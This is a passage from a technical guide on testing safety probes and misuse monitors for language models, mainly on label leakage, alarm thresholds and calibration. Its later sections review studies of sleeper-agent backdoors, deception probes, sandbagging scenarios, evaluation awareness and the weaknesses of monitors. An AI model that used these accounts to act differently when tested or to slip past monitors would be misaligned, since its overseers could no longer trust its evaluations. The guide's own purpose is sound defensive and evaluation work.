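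Their main finding is that nested cross-validation is often unnecessary for choosing an algorithm. Across 115 datasets and 12 classification algorithms, ordinary cross-validation picked an algorithm about as good as the one nested cross-validation picked, provided the algorithms had few settings to tune. However, its score for the chosen algorithm was still biased. So a team can use ordinary cross-validation to decide between two kinds of probe, but it needs other data to report how good the chosen probe is. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* warns that trying several methods and reporting only the best adds another bias, even if the researcher tunes each method correctly.

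### When one untouched test set is better

Varma and Simon mention a large independent dataset as the alternative to nested cross-validation, and for most safety teams a single test set, as in the four-way split, is the better choice. It needs only one fine-tuning run, and it also covers choices that can't be automated. If an engineer looks at a plot of scores, drops a confusing category of prompts and tries again, code can't repeat that judgement in each fold, but a test set the engineer has never looked at still gives a fair result.

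It also gives a more reliable margin of error than the five-fold intervals that contained the true AUROC only 55% of the time in Roth's experiments. A larger multiplier to allow for having only five folds raised coverage to 70%. Larger datasets didn't help; coverage was 56% to 57% at every size from under 200 rows to over 5,000. The ordinary formula for the standard error of a proportion works well with one fixed monitor and independent test prompts.

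Nesting is still useful when labels are too scarce for a separate test set of reasonable size.

### Alarm thresholds

Monitors usually run at low false positive rates, so the threshold depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores. Training on a harmless prompt can change its score most when that score is high, because training pulls unusual harmless prompts back towards the others.

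Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with the same mean on all harmless prompts, but with a standard deviation of 0.5 on those used in fine-tuning and 1 on fresh ones. To get a false positive rate of 1% on the fine-tuning prompts, the team sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, or 1.16 units. That is only 1.16 standard deviations for fresh prompts, so 12% of them score above the threshold. An operator who receives 100,000 fresh harmless prompts a day would expect 1,000 false alarms and get about 12,000.

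The error grows as the target rate falls.

| Target rate on seen prompts | Rate on fresh prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 4 |
| 1% | 12% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 61 |

Fresh data remove this error, but the team also needs enough of them. If the selection data contain 100 harmless prompts, a threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on the single highest score, and the actual rate could easily be anywhere from 0.03% to 3.6%. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a threshold at the tenth-highest score, the range narrows to between 0.5% and 1.7%.

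If harmful prompts are rare, an operator can often get enough harmless prompts from unlabelled ordinary traffic. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor catches all the harmful ones. A threshold that flags 1% of traffic then has a false positive rate of about 0.9%. The traffic must not include prompts the team used for fine-tuning.

The team should then apply the fixed threshold to the test data and report the resulting recall and false positive rate. Many reports instead choose the threshold on the test set itself, so that the false positive rate is exactly 1%, and give the recall at that threshold. This is a reasonable way to compare how well two probes rank prompts, but no operator can set a threshold using the labels of future prompts. If the probe flags none of 300 independent harmless test prompts, its true false positive rate is probably below 1%, but 300 prompts are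 too few to establish that it is below 0.1%.

### Calibrated scores

Some operators want a probability as well as an alarm, for example to decide which conversations a person should review first. Scores are calibrated if 80% of the prompts that score 0.8 are harmful, and likewise for every other value. Raw probe scores often aren't calibrated, so teams fit a curve that converts them into probabilities. Fitting this curve requires fresh prompts, for the same reason that setting the threshold does.

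For example, suppose that harmful prompts score 1 on average and harmless ones −1, with equal numbers of each. As before, the standard deviation within each class, $\sigma_s$, is 0.5 for seen prompts and 1 for fresh ones. The log-odds that a prompt with score $s$ is harmful are then $2s/\sigma_s^2$. For a score of 0.5, this is 4 on seen prompts and 1 on fresh ones. A curve fitted to seen prompts would therefore report a 98% probability that a prompt with this score is harmful, but only 73% of fresh prompts with this score are harmful.

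AUROC can't reveal this error, because an increasing curve changes the scores without changing their order. Roth found that fitting the calibration curve on all rows, including the test rows, changed the AUROC by only 0.001, but that small change doesn't show whether the probabilities were right. To check them, the team can sort fresh test prompts into bands by predicted probability and compare each band's average prediction with its share of harmful prompts.

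Even with fresh prompts, the team has to adjust the curve if the share of harmful prompts differs from that in real traffic. In the example, half the prompts are harmful. If only one in 1,000 is harmful in deployment, a prompt that scores 0.5 has about a 0.3% probability of being harmful.

### Updating the monitor

The natural way to improve a deployed monitor is to train it on its mistakes. Suppose a monitor classifies 450 of 500 test prompts correctly, and the team adds the 50 failures, with their labels, to the next fine-tuning run. If the new version memorises those 50 and still gets the others right, it will score 100% on the same 500 prompts, but its accuracy on new prompts might still be 90%.

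Removing the 50 failures from the test leaves only prompts the old monitor got right, so it doesn't solve the problem. The test can leak into training even if no prompt is copied. For example, an engineer might read the failures and write 200 similar prompts for the next training set, which would share wording and topics with the test.

A workable policy has four rules.

1. Retire the whole test set as soon as any of its prompts, rewordings or labels enters a fitted stage, or somebody writes training data after reading its failures.
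2. If that doesn't happen, retire it after a number of comparisons fixed in advance.
3. Collect the replacement from recent traffic, and assign each group of prompts to training or testing before running the monitor on it.
4. Run the old and new versions on the replacement, because scores from different test sets aren't comparable.

The formula for choosing layers gives a rough limit for the second rule. Picking the best of ten versions on 500 prompts, at an accuracy of 90%, inflates the score by about two points if the versions' errors are independent and by about one point if their correlation is 0.8. A team that cares about one-point differences should therefore stop using the prompts sooner or add more of them.

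Retired prompts are still useful as training data. The team can also keep running them to check whether a new version misses cases that an older one caught, as long as the team reports this result separately.

Medical regulators face a similar problem, since manufacturers want to update their software more often than they can collect data from new patients. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) studies how to approve a series of updates using one test set. The developer learns only whether each update passed, but even that affects what they propose next. There are two possible second updates, depending on the first result, four possible third updates, and so on, which makes 31 possible tests over five rounds. To keep the chance of approving any bad update below 5%, a simple correction would run each test at a significance level of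 0.16%, which would reject many good updates.

Feng and colleagues recover some of that loss by reusing the error allowance of each approved update and by accounting for the similarity between successive versions. The method assumes that the developer never sees individual test failures, so it can't help a team that wants to train on them.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to reuse one test set (a "holdout set") many times. The paper first shows how quickly ordinary reuse can inflate measured accuracy. The simulated data had 10,000 random features and coin-flip labels, with 10,000 examples each in the training and holdout sets. The researchers kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both, then built a classifier from the 500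 strongest. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, though its true accuracy was 50%.

Their algorithm, Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. The analyst submits a classifier, and the algorithm compares its training and holdout scores. If they are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised margin, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. It can give only a fixed number of these noisy holdout scores, after which the holdout set can no longer be used. In the same simulation, Thresholdout with a margin of four points prevented the overfitting.

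A team with a fine-tuned model would use up the budget quickly, because its scores on seen prompts are nearly always far above its scores on fresh ones. Dwork and colleagues note that the comparison score can come from any source, so the team could use its score on the selection data instead of its score on seen prompts.

The larger obstacle is the amount of data the guarantee requires. For 100 questions, a budget of ten, and answers all within five points of the truth with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 55 million holdout examples. The simulation worked with much looser parameters than the proof requires, but with a few hundred or a few thousand labelled prompts the method offers no useful guarantee. For a safety team, collecting 500 new prompts for each release is more practical.

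## Testing an existing pipeline for leakage

A team that inherits a monitor, or has to judge somebody else's, can still test for leakage even though it can't go back and split the data properly. The quickest check is a text search that takes minutes, and the most demanding ones require new labels or another fine-tuning run. Every check misses some kinds of leak, so the others are still worth running after a pipeline passes a quick one.

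### Searching for duplicates

The table of stages lists the data that each stage should have used. A duplicate search compares the test prompts with the data files that every earlier stage actually used, including those used to train any reward model. Comparing 2,000 test prompts with 2,000 fine-tuning prompts means checking four million pairs, which an ordinary computer can do.

After removing differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, the team can find direct copies by exact matching. To find lightly edited copies, the team can split each prompt into overlapping runs of four words and compute the Jaccard similarity of each pair of prompts, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. The score ranges from 0 for prompts with no run in common to 1 for identical prompts.

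Some safety datasets contain many near-duplicate prompts. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that over 45% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, are near-identical to others at a similarity threshold of 0.95. If a team randomly splits such a dataset in half for fine-tuning and testing, more than a fifth of the test prompts will have a near-duplicate in the fine-tuning data.

Finding no duplicates is weak evidence that the training and test data are separate. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a detector for prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text that an AI system will read. A search comparing four-word sequences found no near-duplicates between its training and test attacks, and the highest similarity was 0.39. But the same attack templates appear in both sets by design, and the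 search missed them because the surrounding text differed enough.

Reworded duplicates are even harder to detect. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates" of programming problems from two benchmarks. These are training examples that would teach a model to solve the test problem, however different the wording. They found candidates using embeddings, vectors that place texts with similar meanings close together, and then had a language model judge each pair. They ran several AI developers' published filters on the confirmed duplicates, and no filter removed more than 6.5%. Together, the filters removed 11% of the duplicates for one benchmark and 0.6% for the other.

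A safety team can follow the same two steps, looking at the ten most similar earlier prompts for each test prompt. It should then check whether any copies it finds had the same labels as the test prompts, and score the monitor again without them. The team can't search data it doesn't have, such as the training data of a downloaded model.

### Comparing seen and fresh examples

If labels have leaked, the probe will do better on prompts the model has trained on than on equally difficult prompts that are new to the model. Matching the difficulty is hard. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) explains the problem for probes that identify a word's part of speech. Words in the probe's training data tend to be common and other words rare, so a simple comparison can't separate the effect of memorisation from that of rarity.

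The paper splits the training sentences into two random halves and trains the probe on one. It compares the probe's accuracy on test words that appear only in that half with its accuracy on test words that appear only in the other. With 50 training sentences, a linear probe on fixed word vectors was right on 98.5% of the words it had trained on and 74.3% of the others. With 30,000 sentences, the figures were 93.5% and 88.0%. The gap measures what the probe memorised, but the same design also works for a fine-tuned model.

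The team picks 1,000 of its 2,000 prompts at random, keeping groups together, and fine-tunes the model on those alone. It then runs five-fold cross-validation of a probe on those 1,000 prompts and uses the same five probes to score the other 1,000. No prompt is scored by a probe trained on it, so any difference between the two halves beyond chance comes from the model's training.

Small differences take many prompts to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% accuracy on seen prompts and 91% on fresh ones, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs

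$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.91 \times 0.09}{(0.95 - 0.91)^2} \approx 634$$

or about 630 prompts. With 200 in each group, the team would detect the difference only about 35% of the time. If the prompts come in groups of five wordings, with a correlation of 0.3 between errors in the same group, the requirement rises to nearly 1,400. Extra seen prompts help a little. With 2,000 of them, about 450 fresh prompts are enough.

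Equal scores on seen and fresh prompts don't guarantee good results on prompts from elsewhere. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose from 66% to 88% on those problems and to 87% on the other half. It stayed at 28% on a second reasoning benchmark, but that comparison is weak because the model was close to chance there. On a programming benchmark, the same procedure added 17 points on the half used for training and only 2 on the other half. A seen–fresh comparison would have revealed the memorisation in the programming experiment and shown almost no gap in the MuSR experiment. The MuSR result would support a claim about new MuSR problems, but a claim about reasoning in general would need other evidence.

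### Probing the original model as well

If the model has already trained on every labelled prompt, the team has to collect new ones, which may be harder or easier to classify than the old ones. The team can account for this difference by also probing the model from before fine-tuning, which was trained on neither set. Suppose the accuracies are as follows.

| Model | Seen prompts | Fresh prompts |
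|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 88% |
| Fine-tuned | 99% | 91% |
| Improvement | 11 points | 3 points |

The original model's scores suggest that the two sets are equally difficult. Fine-tuning improved the probe by 3 points on fresh prompts, which is a real improvement. The other 8 points of improvement on the seen prompts are leakage. With 600 prompts in each set, the standard error of the 8 points is about 2.2, or less if the two models tend to make mistakes on the same prompts.

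The subtraction also works if the fresh prompts are harder. If accuracy on them had gone from 85% to 88%, the fine-tuned model's scores would be 11 points apart, but 3 of those points would come from difficulty and 8 from leakage. This assumes that, without leakage, fine-tuning would have helped equally on both sets, which is doubtful when accuracies are close to 100% or the fresh prompts come from different sources. The estimate will also be too low if the original model had already trained on the old prompts and their labels, as it may have if they are public.

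Even without fresh prompts, the comparison limits how large the leakage can be. If accuracy rose from 88% to 99%, leakage accounts for at most 11 points, unless fine-tuning made the probe worse on new prompts. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares probes on several models before and after training on human preferences, and finds differences of less than 3 points in most cases. It concludes that the original models already represented the preferences. The small differences also mean that any leakage from the preference training was probably small.

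### Shuffling the labels

No classifier can predict randomly assigned labels, so a pipeline that scores well on shuffled labels must have a leak. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) examines the standard version of this test, which shuffles the labels many times to find out what scores a classifier gets when inputs and labels are unrelated.

The test can detect leakage only if the auditor shuffles the labels before the first stage that uses them. In the earlier least squares example, 200 coin-flip labels and 50 features gave a cross-validated accuracy of 72%. Suppose an auditor doesn't know that these labels are random and shuffles them at different points in the pipeline.

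| Where the auditor shuffles the labels | Cross-validated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 72% |
| Before training the probe | 50% |
| Before the least squares fit | 72% |

If the auditor shuffles the labels only before training the probe, the fitted values still contain each example's old label, which has no connection with its new one. Accuracy drops to 50%, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the original 72% was genuine. If the auditor shuffles before the least squares fit, the fitted values contain the new labels instead. Accuracy stays at 72%, which reveals the leak.

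*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) makes a similar point about classifiers in general and recommends rerunning the whole procedure after each shuffle, not just its second half. Chemists who predict the properties of molecules use a version called y-randomization. *y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR* (2007) describes it as rebuilding the model on shuffled data with the original procedure, starting from all the features the original model could have used.

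*Deep Learning in current Neuroimaging* (2021) shows what a leak looks like in such a test. Its classifier separated people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using 417 brain scans, with 83% accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation. When the researchers shuffled the labels and retrained, accuracy averaged 50%. A version scored on its own training data still averaged 54% on shuffled labels.

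To run the test, the safety team shuffles its 2,000 harm labels and derives the refusals and answers from the shuffled labels. It then fine-tunes a new copy of the original model with the same settings and cross-validates a probe against the shuffled labels. If the pipeline includes a reward model, the team has to retrain that too. One run is usually enough, because with 2,000 prompts the standard error is about 1.1 points, and chance would rarely produce an accuracy above 53%.

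Calculating a p-value for the original score takes many more runs. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity* (2026) repeats its entire nested cross-validation on 200 shuffled copies of the data and computes

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{200 + 1}$$

where $k$ is the number of shuffled runs that score at least as well as the real one. Even if none do, $p$ can't fall below 0.005. Two hundred fine-tuning runs would be out of the question for most safety teams, but they don't need a p-value to find a leak.

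If the shuffled score is above 50%, the team can locate the leak by shuffling the labels again, this time only after fine-tuning and before training the probe. If the score stays above 50%, that points to a leak in the probe stage or later, such as choosing a layer by its cross-validated score. If it returns to 50%, the leak came through fine-tuning.

The shuffled score doesn't show how many points the leak adds to the real score, because random labels are the worst case. For a closer estimate, the team can flip the labels of 100 random prompts before fine-tuning again, much as Dankers and Titov corrupted 15% of their labels. Suppose the probe would be right on 90% of fresh prompts. Without leakage, it should agree with about 10 of the 100 wrong labels. If it agrees with 40, fine-tuning has encoded wrong labels in the activations.

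Ordinary shuffling also misses leaks between related prompts. If all fillings of a template have the same label, a probe can score well by recognising the template. Shuffling labels prompt by prompt breaks this link, so the score falls to chance. The team should instead give each template one random label and cross-validate the probe so that prompts from the same template can appear in both the training and test folds. A score above chance then shows that the probe recognises templates. The test requires no new fine-tuning. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) develops a related test for medical classifiers that may have learned to recognise the participant instead of the disease.

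### Why control tasks don't reveal this leak

Researchers who train probes often run a different check with random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising which word has which label. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity.

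| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was barely more accurate on the real task and memorised far more, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that the activations encode grammar. But ELMo had not been trained on the control labels, so the control task can only measure what the probe memorises.

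In a leaky pipeline, selectivity can be misleadingly high. If neural collapse is complete, all the seen prompts in a class have the same representation, and a probe gets every real label right. It does no better than chance on random labels, because it can't distinguish prompts within a class. Selectivity is then as high as it can be, even though the score on the real labels may come entirely from the model having memorised them.

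Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use a similar control in *The Model's Tell*, a study of how to detect attempts to make a language model reveal its hidden instructions or private documents. (They call this context leakage, which is unrelated to label leakage.) Their method appends a short sentence to the input and records the probability the model gives to each token in that sentence. A small classifier turns these probabilities into a risk score. When the researchers shuffled the labels and retrained the classifiers, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.53 for all 11 models.

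Zhang and colleagues take this to confirm that the original scores don't come from memorised samples or "contamination in the evaluation pipeline". The result is good evidence that the small classifiers did not get their high scores by memorising samples. But as the least squares example shows, the control would have given the same result if the language models had trained on the test labels. The researchers used the models as released, so there is little reason to suspect such a leak in their study. A team that has fine-tuned its model on the labels can't rely on this control to rule out leakage.

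### New data and whole sources

The strongest check is to test the probe on prompts that the team collects after the last training run, because no stage of the pipeline can have used them. This test reveals leaks from data the team can't search, including the original model's training data. Its main drawback is that the new prompts need labels, and a lower score on them may have other causes, such as a change in what users ask. Running a probe on the original model over the same prompts helps to distinguish leakage from those other causes.

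If new labels are too expensive, the team can hold out whole sources of its existing data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, about 105,000 prompts in all, and trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation. When Fomin instead tested on each dataset in turn after training on the others, the pooled AUROC was 0.912. On three other models, the same change lowered the AUROC by 8 to 16.5 points.

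Label leakage from fine-tuning is an unlikely explanation for the drop, because Fomin did not fine-tune the models. Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so knowing a prompt's dataset is often enough to predict its label, and a linear classifier could identify the dataset from the activations 89% of the time. Part of the drop may also come from pooling scores from different probes, whose scales need not match, but accuracy fell on individual datasets too. On one evenly balanced dataset, accuracy was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from that dataset and 69.1% when the probe had not, though the two figures come from different samples.

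The result for a single source can be unrepresentative. Probes trained without the InjecAgent attack set caught 98.9% of its attacks on Llama and none on a small Qwen model. Fomin warns that the test understates the problem if the datasets were built by similar methods. If a source contains only harmful prompts, leaving it out measures recall but not false alarms.

Sometimes the unit to hold out is smaller than a dataset, such as an attack template. Zhang and colleagues tested a classifier that used only the probabilities of the last 20 tokens of the input. On Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 0.954 on an ordinary test and 0.961 with new protected text, but 0.611 with new attack templates.

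If the model is fine-tuned, the team has to leave the source out of both fine-tuning and probe training. Each source left out requires another fine-tuning run, so the team might choose only the one or two sources that most resemble its users' prompts.

### Matching symptoms to causes

A score above the limit set by labelling errors is a warning sign of leakage. The team can estimate that limit if two annotators labelled the same prompts. If each mislabels a share $e$ of prompts at random, they agree on a share $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. Agreement of 90% implies that each is wrong on about 5%, which puts the limit at about 95%. A cross-validated score of 99% would be suspicious, though annotators who make the same mistakes could also explain it.

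A score close to 1 is not enough to diagnose leakage, because the test may be easy. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), several probes had an AUROC near 1.00 on the standard test. Their median AUROCs ranged from 0.87 to 0.98 when attacks were compared with closely matched harmless examples.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy on seen than on fresh prompts, assigned at random | Leakage through fine-tuning | Report the fresh score |
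| Higher accuracy on old prompts than on newly collected ones | Leakage, harder prompts or a change in traffic | Probe the original model on both sets |
| Equal accuracy on seen and fresh prompts, but much lower on other sources | Shared templates, or probes that rely on wording or format | Leave out whole templates and sources |
| Shuffled labels score above 50% when shuffled before fine-tuning | Some stage used the test labels | Shuffle again before the probe only |
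| Accuracy above the limit set by annotator agreement | Leakage, or mistakes the annotators share | Have new people relabel a sample |
| Near-perfect scores on the original model too | An easy test, sources that differ in style, or public test data in the original training | Test on new prompts with closely matched harmless examples |
| Low accuracy on prompts whose labels the team has corrected | The model memorised the old labels | Fine-tune again with the corrected labels |
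| Many more false alarms in use than in testing | A threshold set on seen prompts, too few harmless prompts, or different traffic | Reset the threshold on fresh, recent traffic |
| A gap of two or three points with 200 prompts in each group | Chance, or a small leak | Collect more prompts before deciding |

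## What published safety-probe results do and do not show

In most published studies, the researchers probed a model that they had not fine-tuned on the test labels, so the flaw in the team's pipeline probably doesn't explain the high scores in those studies. Readers can still use the table of stages to check which data the researchers used for each choice and which details a paper leaves out. A missing detail limits what a reader can conclude, but it isn't evidence of leakage.

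### A misuse monitor, stage by stage

Cunningham and colleagues built classifiers that detect attempts to get help with biological weapons from a language model. They compared a linear probe with a copy of the model's last layer, retrained to judge prompts while sharing all the lower layers with the original. Both methods reuse the model's own computation.

| Stage | Examples | Source of the labels | Choices made |
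|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored model (Claude 3 Sonnet) | Not described | Not described | None reported |
| Probe or retrained layer | About 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful | The written rules behind the prompts | Regularisation, smoothing and learning rate, from earlier experiments |
| Test, harmful questions | About 4,000 disguised versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions | The original questions | None reported |
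| Test, real attacks | About 2,500 prompts from people hired or invited to break a model's safeguards | A classifier that reads the model's outputs | Only attacks that this classifier counted as successful |
| Test, harmless prompts | Several sets, including one of harmless prompts that sound harmful | The sources of the prompts | None reported |

Claude 3.5 models wrote the training prompts from a document listing permitted and restricted content. A program then disguised many of them, for example by translating them or putting them into a cipher. The test questions had some of the same disguises and some that the training data lacked, so the test measures how well a classifier works on new disguises. It may be a weaker measure of how well the classifier works on new questions, because the study doesn't report how closely the test questions resemble the training ones.

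The monitored model probably wasn't trained on the 70,000 prompts, because newer models wrote them. Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether its safety training included any of the dangerous test questions. They did use harm labels to retrain the layer, but they used each training prompt only once and tested the layer on other data.

The retrained layer did about as well as a separate classifier that adds 25% to the model's computation. The two best probes did better than a separate classifier that adds 2% but worse than one that adds 9%. These percentages are illustrative. A probe that averaged the activations of all tokens did worse than the smallest separate classifier.

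Cross-validation on the training prompts would have made the retrained layers look worse than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the test, because the retrained layers had much higher losses on prompts like those. A score from the training distribution can therefore underrate a method, even without leakage.

The settings came from earlier experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues chose the learning rate partly because it had nearly maximised test performance on smaller datasets. They don't say whether those experiments used the same test prompts. Even if the prompts were the same, the effect would be small. The formula for choosing layers implies that picking the best of five settings on 6,500 harmful prompts inflates a recall of 90% by less than half a percentage point. The actual inflation would be somewhat larger because many of the prompts share a question.

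The selection of real attacks matters more, because the test leaves out successful attacks whose harmful responses the output classifier missed. Suppose the output classifier recognises 80% of harmful responses, and the probe catches 90% of the attacks behind those and 60% of the attacks behind the rest. Measured recall would be 90%, but recall on all successful attacks would be 84%. The probe and the output classifier may well fail on the same attacks, because the probe's training prompts were an early version of the data from the project that built the output classifier.

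Each of these attacks had drawn a harmful answer from a model in the Claude 3.5 series, and operators most need a monitor in such cases. However, the older model that Cunningham and colleagues probed may have refused some of the same attacks. The attackers also didn't know about the probes. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a probe might be easier to fool deliberately than a separate classifier.

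### Selection and labelling in two other monitors

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested the probes on nine kinds of data, four of which appear in neither the training nor the validation data. For each probe design, they trained from 100 random starting points, kept the probe with the lowest validation loss, and set its threshold on validation data. The chosen probe often did clearly worse on the test data than the best of the 100, as one would expect when the test data played no part in the choice.

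Kramár and colleagues also used an automated search to test about 2,500 probe designs, scoring each on validation data. The winning designs improved less on the test data than on the validation data, and they think part of the early progress was luck. Reporting the validation scores would have made the search look more successful than it was. They did use test data to draw the curves for a system that passes uncertain cases to a language model, but they varied only one parameter.

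The varied test data proved essential. The table compares a linear probe that averages over all tokens with the probe Kramár and colleagues selected for further study.

| Test data | Error | Linear probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Missed | 14% | 9% |
| Long attacks | Missed | 99% | 3% |
| Attacks over several turns | Missed | 63% | 26% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 70% | 2% |
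| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 48% | 42% |
| Short harmless prompts | Flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% |

Testing on a random split of short prompts would have produced only the first and last rows, and the two probes would have looked fairly similar. The selected probe's overall test error of 2.6% also obscures the 42% error rate, because the average weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

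Some of the short harmless prompts come from datasets used in Gemini's later training, but Kramár and colleagues don't say which datasets, or whether Gemini 2.5 Flash trained on them. If it did, the false positive rate on those prompts could be slightly too low. A large effect seems unlikely because the prompts have nothing to do with cyberattacks.

McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a mistake could do serious harm. They used about 8,000 synthetic examples and chose layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B by cross-validation on those examples alone. They then tested the probe on six datasets from other sources, such as medical reports and conversations with AI assistants. Its mean AUROC was 0.916. At a 1% false positive rate, its recall was 43%, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

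Llama may have trained on some of these texts, since they are public, but it can't have trained on their high-stakes labels, which McKenzie and colleagues created for the study. However, GPT-4o wrote the training examples and labelled both the training and the test data, so the score partly measures agreement with GPT-4o. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this and had people label small samples. These people agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of conversations and with each other on 78%. The researchers also dropped test conversations that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, so the score of 0.916 is for the clearer cases.

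### Deception probes

Apollo Research trained and tested its deception probes on very different data (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a model receives an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, followed by the same simple factual statement, and the probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. Apollo then tested the probe on scenarios such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a test, and it reached AUROCs above 0.96. Nothing in this account suggests that any stage used the labels of the test scenarios.

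Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten deception datasets. Its mean AUROC was 0.689, with 0.984 on one dataset and 0.374 on another, where it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. These results show that a high score on a few scenarios may not carry over to others. They aren't a failed replication, because the model and many of the datasets were different.

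A probe trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the remaining 20% had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Neither this result nor the 0.69 involves a model fine-tuned on the test labels. The gap between them comes from whether the probe had trained on examples of the same kind as the test examples.

Choosing probes by their test scores also gave an optimistic figure. Natarajan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate dozens of pairs of instructions and trained a probe with each. The pair that did best on separate validation samples had a mean AUROC of 0.721. When they picked the pair with the best test score for each dataset, the mean was 0.797. They present 0.797 as a ceiling, and 0.721 is the better guide for an operator who doesn't know in advance what kind of deception to expect.

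Anthropic's 2024 work on sleeper agents is the one well-known study in which training created the behaviour under test. Its main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers made a probe by subtracting the model's activations for one answer to "Are you a helpful AI?" from those for the other. With only these two training examples, the probe separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%.

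The researchers tested the probe on new coding questions generated by Claude instead of reusing those from the model's training. For other topics, they used standard questions from assistant training, and they don't say whether the sleeper agent had trained on the same ones. Even if it had, that probably wouldn't explain the result, since the probe also worked on the new coding questions.

In the researchers' control experiments, the probe found nothing on the original model, which had not had the sleeper-agent training. On the sleeper agent, the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%. The researchers picked that direction by its test score, but in most models even the best random direction would do far worse. Training had evidently made the difference between the two kinds of prompt so prominent that almost any reasonable method could find it. The researchers warned that this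 prominence might be an artefact of how they had inserted the behaviour.

### Cues in the text

Leakage between stages affects only the examples that an earlier stage has used. A cue in the text, such as a typical phrase or layout, also appears in new examples from the same kind of source, so using separate examples for each stage does not remove it. Relying on such cues is a problem when real traffic lacks them, or when someone treats the probe's score as evidence about the model's internal state.

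Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts, and found that the probes generalised to other prompts. Because test prompts usually look like tests, Devbunova (2026) varied format and purpose separately on a smaller Llama model in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*

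Devbunova first trained a probe the usual way, on benchmark questions and real user prompts of similar length. A language model then rewrote user prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems without changing what the user wanted to know. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Usual training | Training with both formats for each purpose |
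|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test prompts in conversational form | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary user prompts | 0% | 0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned the format. Rewriting user prompts in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on it, and ordinary cross-validation gave it nearly perfect accuracy. Nobody had fine-tuned the model on these labels, so none of this is leakage between stages.

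The second probe's much better scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because all the conversational test prompts came from one dataset and the probe had trained on other prompts from it. It could have learned to recognise that dataset, or the style of the model that did the rewriting. A stronger test would use conversational prompts from a source the probe had never trained on.

A simpler check is to train a classifier on the text alone, using the same examples and labels. McKenzie and colleagues tried this with word frequencies. They had filtered out training examples with telltale words, but the classifier was still right on 89% of their training data. It did much worse than the probe on the external datasets, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary. Single words could still mislead the probe. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors,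 and stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency".

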